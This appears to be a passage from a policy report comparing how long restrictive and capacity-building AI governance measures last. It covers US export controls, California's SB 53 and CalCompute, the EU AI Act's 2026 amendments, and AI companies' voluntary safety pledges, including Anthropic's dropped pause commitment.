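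The government kept its power to impose export controls after the Diffusion Rule ended in May 2025, although the rule's end had looked like the end of federal controls on AI models. In June 2026 the same administration used that power well beyond chips, without needing a new law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the government now has a licensing system for AI models in practice, although the president's executive order of the same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

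Congress also gave the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, $235 million for 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million, an increase of 76%. The increase is about 18 times CAISI's entire budget. If Congress agrees to it, export controls will have added more to public capacity than the programme that Commerce set up to build it, though most of the added capacity would be for tracking shipments and investigating companies, not testing models.

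### California's SB 53 and CalCompute

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, contains both a restriction and a capacity-building project. Because the same legislators passed both on the same day, the law comes close to providing the comparison that the survival studies lack.

The restrictive part applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish an AI safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million from them for a violation. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

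The capacity-building part of SB 53 is CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for researchers and others who can't afford their own. The law only sets up a group of academics, labour representatives, technical experts and others to design the cluster and report to the legislature by January 2027, and even this section takes effect only if the state appropriates money for it. SB 53 provided none, and it is not clear that California has provided any since.

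The duties on developers took effect on schedule on 1 January 2026 without another vote, while CalCompute still needed money from a budget. This supports the argument from legal defaults, but it does not yet show which part would last longer once both were running. The difference also has a simple political explanation, since legislators who like a project but can't afford it can vote for it, take the credit, and leave the cost to a later budget. They had already done this once with CalCompute, which was also in SB 1047, the stricter AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

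The restrictive part includes some protection against drift. California's Department of Technology must review every year whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer still make sense, and recommend changes to the legislature. In September 2026 the academics Rob Reich and Deirdre Mulligan advised the department on implementing the law, according to Stanford HAI's page for *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy* (2022), which also lists newer papers. The annual review makes the definitions easier to update, but the legislature can ignore the department's recommendations.

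Congress is the more immediate threat to SB 53, because a federal statute can override a state one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. In June 2026 Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would also put existing federal AI programmes into statute, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

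The following month Obernolte turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (introduction covered in Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would require developers of the most advanced models to undergo outside audits, report incidents and assess catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on company size. Its sponsors want uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026).

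If Congress passed something like this, parts of SB 53 might lose their force while developers faced similar or stricter duties under federal law. A study that followed only the California provision would record that the restriction ended after a year or two, even though developers still had to report safety incidents. CalCompute would still have no computers, but it would probably be safe from a federal override because it doesn't regulate anyone.

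### Type, legal form and changes of government

The table lists the main provisions. "On agencies" marks a restriction that binds the government itself.

| Provision | Type | Legal form | Fate by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventories of AI uses | Restrictive, on agencies | Executive order, then a five-year statute | In force under three administrations |
| AI support centre | Capacity-building | Statute with a five-year sunset clause | Opened; legal basis due to end in December 2025 |
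| AI Training Act | Capacity-building | Statute with a ten-year sunset clause | In force until 2032 |
| Reports from AI developers | Restrictive | Executive order | Ended in January 2025 |
| Safeguards on government AI | Restrictive, on agencies | Memo, with a statutory duty to issue guidance | Weaker version since April 2025 |
| DNA screening | Restrictive | Conditions on federal research funding | In doubt after a missed 2025 deadline for revision |
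| AI Research Resource pilot | Capacity-building | Executive order | Continued after the order ended |
| Recruitment of AI specialists | Capacity-building | Executive order | Ended in 2025 |
| Testing centre (CAISI) | Capacity-building | Departmental decision | New name and mission; about $10 million a year |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Restrictive | Regulation | Dropped in May 2025, before most duties applied |
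| Export control powers | Restrictive | Permanent statute | In force; used against AI models in June 2026 |
| SB 53's duties on developers | Restrictive | State statute | In force since January 2026 |
| CalCompute | Capacity-building | State statute that needs an appropriation | No confirmed funding |

A measure's legal form predicts its survival better than whether it restricts or builds capacity. No legislature has repealed any of the statutory provisions of either kind. Every provision that disappeared in 2025 was one the executive branch could end by itself. Even among the safeguards on government AI, only the part backed by statute survived.

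Among provisions without their own statute, the programmes outlasted the restrictions on companies. The reporting duty and the Diffusion Rule ended within four months of the change of president, while the testing centre and the research pilot continued. One would expect the opposite if restrictions were inherently durable. The pattern fits Wilson's account of politics fairly well, because a few rich companies bore the cost of the two restrictions, while the programmes cost taxpayers very little. The new administration could also use the programmes for its own purposes, such as comparing American models with Chinese ones.

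Few of these results are independent, because one administration made nearly all of the decisions within about five months, and it had promised to remove obstacles to AI development. A president who distrusted AI companies and wanted to cut spending might have closed the testing centre and kept the reporting duty. SB 53 has not yet been through a change of governor. Newsom's successor takes office in January 2027.

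## The European Union's 2026 changes to its AI Act

In the American cases, restrictions and programmes often had different legal forms, which makes their survival hard to compare. The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of provision in a single law. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, amended several of these provisions at once.

The Act came into force in August 2024, but its parts start to apply on different dates. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed changes in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), as part of a wider campaign to cut paperwork and make European firms more competitive. The European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, then negotiated the final text, also called the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Every provision faced the same pressure to reduce burdens, but the results differed.

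| Provision | 2024 Act | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bans | Apply from 2 February 2025 | No change | No change |
| Bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child abuse material | None | None | Apply from 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties: listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | When standards or other support are ready, but by 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
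| High-risk duties: AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | When standards or other support are ready, but by 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI literacy | Firms must try to ensure a sufficient level among staff | Governments must encourage firms to do so | Firms must take measures that support it |
| National sandboxes | Due by 2 August 2026 | No change | Due by 2 August 2027 |
| AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models and some products built on them | Supervises more products | Supervises more products, with detailed powers to inspect and fine |

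### The bans

The original Act banned eight practices, including social scoring and collecting faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The Commission didn't propose changing any of these bans or adding new ones. The Council added a ban on "nudifier" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material to its negotiating position in March 2026, and Parliament put forward a similar ban on non-consensual intimate content, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

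The new bans cover more than apps built to make such images. A company also may not sell a general image generator if users can easily and repeatedly make them with it, unless the company has reasonable safeguards. The preamble suggests training the model to refuse, filtering its output and letting people report misuse. These safeguards may be expensive for a firm with a popular image generator. Legislators gave firms about four months to prepare, with no official technical standard to follow.

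Parliament and the Council were therefore willing to impose new costs during a revision meant to reduce them. This fits Weaver's argument about blame, since few politicians would want to explain a vote against banning software that turns photographs of people into fake nudes.

The survival of the older bans is less impressive. They had applied for only 17 months when the legislators adopted the Omnibus, and several forbid things that few European companies were selling, so lifting the bans would probably have saved businesses very little.

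### Why the high-risk duties slipped

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is used for certain sensitive decisions, such as ranking job applicants, or if it is a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts. The developer of a high-risk system must meet requirements on data quality, accuracy, documentation and human oversight.

These requirements are written in general terms. Training data must be "sufficiently representative", for example, but the Act doesn't specify how to measure that for a hiring tool. European standards bodies were supposed to fill in the details. A firm that follows an official standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without a standard, the firm has to devise its own tests and may learn years later that a regulator expected different ones.

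The EU delayed this restriction before it applied to anyone because the capacity to implement it was missing. The standards were late, and so were the national authorities that enforce the rules and approve the outside assessors some developers must use. In the preamble, Parliament and the Council cite both delays and say that keeping the original date would have risked a significant increase in costs.

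The Act's transparency duties support this explanation. Among other things, they require firms to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. They too were due to start on 2 August 2026, and they began on time. By then the Commission had published guidelines, and experts had developed a voluntary code of practice on marking AI-generated content, according to the Baltic law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The main concession was that firms with generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to make the output detectable as AI-generated, two months earlier than the Commission had proposed. But transparency duties also cost less to meet than high-risk ones, so readiness may not be the only reason they began on time.

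The missing standards explain why legislators delayed the duties better than they explain the length of the delay. Under the Commission's plan, the duties for listed uses would have started six months after it confirmed that enough support for compliance was available. If it had confirmed this on 1 January 2027, developers of hiring software would have had to comply from 1 July. The final law replaced this mechanism with fixed dates, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. Fixed dates are easier to plan around, but legislators chose the latest ones that the Commission's plan would have allowed, and the duties won't start sooner if the standards are ready early.

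This case fits poorly with the argument that restrictions last because they continue by default, since a default does little to protect a restriction when everyone with a veto wants the same change. The high-risk duties were in a permanent statute and would have started automatically. Stopping them required the Commission, Parliament and Council to agree on a new law within about eight months, which they did with six days to spare.

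A postponement can also have permanent effects. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties begin, as long as their design doesn't change significantly. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same tool in 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a competitor that launches a month later must meet them. Under the old date, only tools launched before August 2026 would have qualified, so the delay adds 16 months of new products to the exemption. Many of these products will lose the exemption when their makers redesign them, and developers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. But the exemption gives firms that are nearly ready to launch a reason to do so before the duties begin.

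The Omnibus narrowed the duties as well. It moved machinery out of the group of products that must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly, and required the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. If the Commission does this well, workers who use AI-controlled machines may lose little protection.

### The AI literacy duty

The Act's main training provision applies to nearly every organisation that develops AI or uses it professionally. From 2 February 2025, these organisations had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. A bank using a chatbot might have to teach its employees that the chatbot can invent facts.

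The Commission wanted to lift this duty from firms altogether. It argued that a single rule didn't suit every organisation and that compliance was a particular burden for small companies. Under its proposal, the Commission and national governments would have encouraged firms to train their staff, and a firm that ignored them would have broken no rule. (The proposal kept separate training duties for organisations that use high-risk systems, but those are now among the postponed rules.)

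The Council also preferred a voluntary approach, while Parliament wanted something stricter, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They settled on a weaker legal duty. Firms must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but the law now states that they don't have to guarantee a particular level for any individual.

How much weaker the new wording is depends on how regulators would have read the old wording, in which "to their best extent" already excused a firm that made a serious effort and failed. The change probably matters more for firms that do very little. Under the old text, a regulator could have argued that a single half-hour video did not produce a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now the firm can reply that the law only requires it to support literacy, and that the video did so.

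The literacy duty may have become stronger in one respect. The Act's original list of finable offences omitted it, but for AI systems that the EU's AI Office supervises, the Omnibus allows fines for breaking any applicable provision, whether or not it was on that list. A few very large companies may therefore face a clearer penalty for breaking the duty, even though it is now looser.

The Omnibus also requires the Commission and national governments to support firms' efforts, which could include offering training. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. This support is the closest the provision comes to public capacity-building, and it has no budget of its own. The financial estimate attached to the Commission's proposal covered new work for the AI Office but not literacy.

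The literacy duty did have some defenders. In *EU AI Act* (2026), the German learning platform AI Campus welcomed the duty's survival. Training providers benefit when the law requires training, but one article published after the event is poor evidence that they affected the result. Parliament and the Council also softened another of the Commission's cuts, a plan to stop requiring developers to register systems that they had judged not to be high-risk after all. They kept the registration but shortened the form, so they may have kept the literacy duty because they were generally reluctant to remove rules entirely.

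### Sandboxes and national authorities

The Act also requires governments to build some capacity of their own. Each member state must have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment in which firms can develop and test AI systems before selling them. A start-up with a medical AI product, for instance, could learn from officials what evidence it will need.

The Commission had kept the sandbox deadline of 2 August 2026, but the final law gives governments another year. The delay may do less harm than it seems to. Under the original timetable, the sandboxes were due on the same day as the high-risk duties for listed uses. They are now due four months before those duties, which gives firms a little time to use them.

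Governments have also been slow to appoint the authorities that enforce the Act. By 2 August 2025, each had to name a market surveillance authority, which investigates AI systems on sale, and a notifying authority, which approves outside assessors. Most were behind schedule a week before the deadline, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025). By 17 June 2026, nine of the 27 states had named both, 12 had made some progress, and six had named neither, according to the tracking site artificialintelligenceact.eu.

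The bans apply in all 27 countries, but it isn't clear who would investigate a breach in a country without a market surveillance authority.

A government that dislikes a restriction may benefit from being slow to implement it. The late appointment of authorities was one of the official reasons for postponing the high-risk duties, so governments that missed their deadline for appointing them helped justify the postponement. These delays need not have been deliberate, since it is hard to recruit AI specialists on public salaries.

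### The AI Office

The Commission's AI Office gained the most from the Omnibus. It alone now supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, and most AI products whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can enter a company's premises, demand access to its AI systems, and impose daily penalties until the company complies.

On 2 August 2026, as scheduled in the original Act, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

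The EU is adding staff more slowly than legal powers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the new powers began. The Commission estimated that the additional work in its Omnibus proposal would need 53 full-time staff, 15 moved from other tasks and 38 newly hired. Unlike American officials, whose testing centre depends on companies' consent, the EU's officials have strong legal rights to examine models, but they may not have enough people to use those rights.

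Under the final law, the office is to receive "adequate resources", but the law gives no figure and leaves the decision to the normal budget process. The Commission had estimated the cost at about €11.9 million over 2026 and 2027. For 2027, it planned to take about €6.3 million from the AI budget of the Digital Europe Programme, which is meant to speed up the development and use of AI. The plan would therefore pay for enforcing restrictions with money from a capacity-building programme.

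The office's powers have no end date, but its funding is less certain. The EU's current long-term budget ends in December 2027, the month in which the first high-risk duties begin. The office is partly protected because it can charge a company the full cost of an investigation that finds a violation, and developers pay for any tests the law requires before a product goes on sale. But it needs investigators before it can find a violation, and any fines it collects go into the EU's general budget. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

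### Were the bans more durable than the training duty?

The simplest reading of the Omnibus is that bans proved more durable than training requirements. The original bans and the AI literacy training requirement were in the same law and took effect on the same day. The same legislators then reviewed both, keeping every ban but weakening the training requirement. None of the American cases allows such a close comparison.

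But firms pay for the training that the literacy duty requires, and the duty had no public budget that a legislature could cut. It is therefore a restrictive provision with a capacity-building purpose. The comparison is between two kinds of restriction, so it can't show whether bans outlast grants.

Alternatively, provisions may survive when they are already in force and cost little to keep. This explains the bans and the postponed high-risk duties quite well. It explains the literacy duty less well, because that duty was already in force and cost most firms little.

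The total cost of a rule may matter more than its cost to each firm. Suppose a million organisations have to provide AI literacy training at an average cost of €300 each per year, or €300 million a year in total. A ban that costs three companies €10 million each costs only €30 million, even though each of the three has far more reason to complain. A government looking for a large reduction in the burden of regulation would start by cutting the training requirement.

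This runs against the expectation, based on Wilson's table, that a few rich firms would win relief before many small ones. The rules for general-purpose models are an even clearer exception, because they fall mainly on a handful of wealthy developers and the Omnibus did not change their main duties. One possible reason is that most of these developers are American, while every member state has small businesses that its politicians want to help. The Commission repeatedly mentioned small firms when it justified its changes.

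Whether a provision was ready to apply explains more of the pattern than whether it restricted firms or built public capacity. Legislators postponed both the high-risk duties, which restrict firms, and the national sandboxes, which are public capacity, by at least a year. The duties depended on standards that didn't exist, and governments hadn't finished building the sandboxes. Legislators mostly kept the original date for the transparency duties, which had guidance. The literacy duty is the exception, because legislators weakened it even though firms could already comply with it.

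This evidence comes from one negotiation, less than two years after the Act came into force. December 2027, when the high-risk duties are due to begin, should provide a better test. If they begin on time even though the standards are late again, a fixed date in a statute can protect a restriction even when firms and regulators aren't ready for it. A second postponement would suggest that restrictions that need new technical capacity are much less secure than simple bans, even with a fixed start date.

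## What AI companies did with their pledges

The EU needed a new law, agreed by three institutions over about eight months, to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems. A company can postpone or drop a pledge by editing a web page, and it can abandon a promise not to build weapons about as easily as a promise to pay for research. So if restrictions usually last longer than capacity-building because they are hard to repeal, companies' pledges to restrict themselves should last no longer than their pledges to build capacity.

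Reputation gives companies some reason to keep their pledges, since a company that breaks one may have to explain itself to customers, employees and journalists. But this only works if somebody notices, and a large contract may matter more to the company than its reputation.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Their promises included testing their models for dangers, protecting them from theft, labeling AI-generated images and sound, and supporting research and education. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, so the commitments didn't end when Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025.

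Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal a model. They searched the 16 companies' own public documents up to 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest by discussion.

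The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The worst result was for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The results section of the paper gives 22.9%. The gap comes from Palantir, which has full marks in one table of the longer version and zero in the text.)

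A company may have scored zero because it did nothing or because it published nothing. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against theft, so the 17% probably underestimates what they do. A point doesn't always mean much either. Adobe earned one for education by launching an initiative to teach AI and other digital skills to 30 million people by 2030, before anyone could know whether it would succeed. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, but most would have done that anyway to sell them.

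The scores Wang and colleagues gave for each indicator allow a rough comparison of limits on conduct with promises of resources, though the researchers didn't make that comparison themselves. Palantir counts as zero on model weights in the table.

| Indicators | Points earned | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangers and securing weights | 25 of 96 | 26% |
| The same, plus public reporting | 97 of 208 | 47% |
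| The same, plus public reporting and labelling AI content | 156 of 272 | 57% |
| Research and education | 29 of 64 | 45% |

Companies did much worse on restrictive commitments than on research and education if only testing and security count as restrictive, but better if reporting and labelling count too. The labelling scores are inflated, because half the companies made no image or audio models and generally got the points automatically.

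Scores varied more within each kind of pledge than between the two kinds. Twelve companies earned the point for advancing safety research and eight the one for education, but none earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

Vague wording also made some commitments easy to keep. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that companies were technically meeting most of their commitments, though often weakly. The companies had promised to reward outsiders who reported problems with their systems. In mid-2024, Google, Microsoft and Meta ran such schemes but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. Wang and colleagues later gave Microsoft the full score on this commitment. Microsoft may have widened its scheme by then, but the two assessments also used different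 standards.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI earned the point for advancing safety research, although it had apparently broken a much more specific research promise of its own. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. It committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" ("compute" means computing power, mostly specialised chips).

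The team lasted ten months, until OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. The sources were anonymous, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

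One source said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had 10,000 chips in July 2023. The promise could have meant any of these:

- 20% every year for four years, or 2,000 chips at a time and 8,000 chip-years in total;
- 5% a year, or 500 chips at a time and 2,000 chip-years in total;
- 1% a year for three years and 17% in the fourth, which is also 2,000 chip-years but only 100 chips at the start.

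On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team 100 chips in early 2024 and said it was on schedule. Disbanding the team makes that defence hard to believe, though OpenAI could still have given the remaining chips to other safety researchers. OpenAI probably broke the promise, but the promise was so vague that even the people it was meant to help couldn't say exactly when.

OpenAI's 20% pledge also applied only to the computing power it had in July 2023. If its total had tripled every year, the pledged amount would have been about 2% of the total two years later (20% ÷ 3^2).

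The promise worked much like an authorisation in Congress. OpenAI had announced an amount, but the team still had to compete with the rest of the company for chips from a budget that managers reviewed every quarter.

The team also lost its main defender. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, voted to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Kahn's sources said that nobody else on the team had the influence to win arguments about chips. Five of the sources thought the shortage got worse after November, but another said it had existed from the start, so Sutskever's absence can't be the whole explanation.

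### Safety grants and AI courses

Companies have a better record on smaller sums. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum. That October it announced a fund for independent safety research, with a little over $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropists. The fund has since made grants to outside researchers, so the companies kept at least the main part of the promise.

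The promise cost little to keep. Even if the four companies had paid the whole $10 million, they would have contributed an average of $2.5 million each.

The fund also shows how a company can use one kind of pledge to answer questions about another. In January 2025 the Brennan Center, a legal research institute at New York University, collected progress reports from companies, including one that Schrantz (2025) sent on behalf of Amazon. Google's report listed the $10 million fund under its commitment to test its own models for dangers. Paying other people to develop better tests is useful, but it doesn't show that Google had tested its own models thoroughly. (The report also listed tests that Google had run itself.)

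In 2025 several companies made larger promises about education. In June more than 60 companies and other organisations signed a White House pledge to provide AI lessons, tools or teacher training over four years. In July, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to put $23 million into a training academy run by the American Federation of Teachers, a trade union. The academy aims to reach 400,000 teachers in five years. In September OpenAI said it would certify 10 million Americans in AI skills by 2030.

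It is too early to call these promises kept or broken. OpenAI's will be fairly easy to check if the company publishes the number of certificates, although a certificate doesn't prove that someone learned much. The White House pledge set no minimum contribution, so a company would find it difficult to break.

These promises may also pay for themselves, unlike limits on what a company may sell. A teacher who learns to use one company's chatbot may introduce it to hundreds of pupils, so the company has a commercial reason to continue.

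### Bans on military work

OpenAI's usage policy once forbade customers to use its models for "military and warfare". In January 2024 the company replaced it with a shorter policy that still forbade customers to "develop or use weapons" but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules, and that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project with the Pentagon's research agency to make widely used software more secure.

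Critics pointed out that a language model can contribute to killing without being a weapon, for instance if an army intelligence analyst uses it to summarise reports on possible targets. OpenAI's work later expanded beyond software security when it announced a partnership with the defence company Anduril in December 2024 on systems for stopping hostile drones.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the list in February 2025. In its new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and refers to international law and human rights, but doesn't rule out any particular application.

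Senior Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika defended the change in a blog post. They cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Human Rights Watch replied that the decision showed why voluntary principles can't replace regulation.

Google's pledge lasted almost seven years, longer than many government AI measures. Google probably gave up little revenue at first, because in 2018 the Pentagon was spending much less on the kind of AI Google could offer. By 2025 the possible contracts were much larger and several competitors were already pursuing them. The employees who had pushed Google into the pledge in 2018 probably also had less bargaining power after several rounds of layoffs.

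Some restrictions on military work held. In February 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop contract terms that barred using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. A company can evidently keep a restriction despite serious consequences when its leaders care enough about it.

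### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included most of the leading American developers and companies from Europe, Asia and the Middle East. Each promised to publish an AI safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set out how the company would test its models and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

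At least ten of the 16 had published a framework by the end of 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Some were late. xAI had only a draft at the deadline. It promised to revise the draft within three months, but the final version took about six. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 12 companies with frameworks, but that total probably includes some, such as Nvidia, that signed after the summit.

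Publishing a document takes little effort, and anyone can check whether it exists. Keeping the promise not to deploy a dangerous model is much harder, but each company sets its own limits and usually runs the tests that show whether a model has exceeded them. None of the 16 companies is publicly known to have cancelled a model because it couldn't make it safe enough. That could mean that no model has been too dangerous, or that the limits are too loose to matter.

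Outside assessors have given low marks to the safety practices behind these documents. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, published grades for eight developers. The best overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI, and no company got higher than a D for its plans to control AI systems more capable than people. The institute has strong views on the subject and chose the criteria, but a panel of outside experts did the grading.

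### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became capable of helping someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. If the safeguards weren't ready, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

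Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stronger safeguards are now in the second group, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

It still promises to delay in some circumstances if it has a model that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams.

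| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until the lead has gone |
| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Match them, and delay if necessary |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last situation is the one that worries Anthropic. It says that this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

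Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one developer might not make the world safer. Suppose three developers each add one percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls from three points to two. But Anthropic thinks that if it paused, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. If that led the other two to add 1.5 points each, the total would return to three.

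Whether the pause helps depends on how much one company's presence restrains the others, which nobody has measured. A company has an interest in believing that its own presence makes everyone safer. Every developer can make the same argument against pausing, and if they all do, nobody pauses.

Another reason Anthropic (2026) gives is that its tests were less conclusive than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies might settle the question, but more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. The restriction was therefore hard to apply partly because the capacity to test for the danger was missing, as with the EU's high-risk duties.

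The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The company says some of the highest security standards are impossible without help from governments, which have been slow to act.

Critics reply that the promise was valuable because it required a sacrifice. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, argue that a real pause would have been a credible warning and might have pushed governments to act. A report calling the risk unacceptable won't have the same effect, they say, if the company releases the model anyway. They also worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

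Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that safety promises from AI companies are now worthless.

Anthropic has answered the charge that it broke its word by saying that the policy was always open to revision. The policy also had an escape clause from the start. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, the second version widened the clause to cover any competitor about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But the clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic didn't correct people who thought the promise was firm.

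The change alarmed them at first, but they later came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They think it is better to be honest about a promise than to leave one in place that the company won't follow. The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. Anthropic mostly writes these reports itself and must seek an outside review only in certain cases.

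Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already built. Since May 2025 it has filtered out requests for help with chemical and biological weapons and kept its model weights under tighter security, and it promises to maintain or improve both safeguards whatever its competitors do. It had not yet met the stronger standards it gave up. This fits the earlier argument that firms become less hostile to a rule once they have paid to comply with it.

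Anthropic changed even its existing safeguards before it had to meet them. In May 2025, the same month it first applied its stricter security standard, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model didn't much affect the risk.

Revisions have become frequent. Anthropic lists three further versions between 2 April and 26 May 2026. It publishes old versions and marks the changes in most of the recent ones, so outsiders don't have to keep their own copies. Its board must approve every revision. These rules make a quiet withdrawal harder, but the approval still comes from within the company that made the promise.

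### Type, cost and ease of checking

Three features might explain which pledges survived: whether they were restrictive, how much they cost the company, and how easily outsiders could check them.

| Pledge | Type | Cost of keeping it | Could outsiders check? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no military uses | Restrictive | High | The wording, but not every use | Withdrawn in 2024 |
| Google: no weapons | Restrictive | Low, then high | The wording, but not every contract | Withdrawn in 2025 |
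| Anthropic: pause if safeguards aren't ready | Restrictive | Potentially very high | Partly | Withdrawn in 2026 |
| Anthropic: safeguards already in use | Restrictive | Moderate, partly paid | Partly | Kept so far |
| White House: protect model weights | Restrictive | Moderate to high | Hardly | Unverifiable for most companies |
| Seoul: publish a safety framework | Restrictive | Low | Easily | Kept by at least ten of 16, some late |
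| OpenAI: 20% of computing power | Capacity-building | High | Hardly | Broken, according to Kahn's sources |
| Safety research fund | Capacity-building | Low | Fairly easily | Largely kept |
| AI education, 2025 | Capacity-building | Low, or even profitable | Partly | Not yet due |

How much a company would have had to sacrifice best explains whether it kept a pledge. Companies gave up the pledges that would have lost them major contracts, a large share of their chips or their place in the AI race, and mostly kept those that required little. This was true of both restrictions and promises of resources. Once the size of the sacrifice is taken into account, the type of pledge explains very little more.

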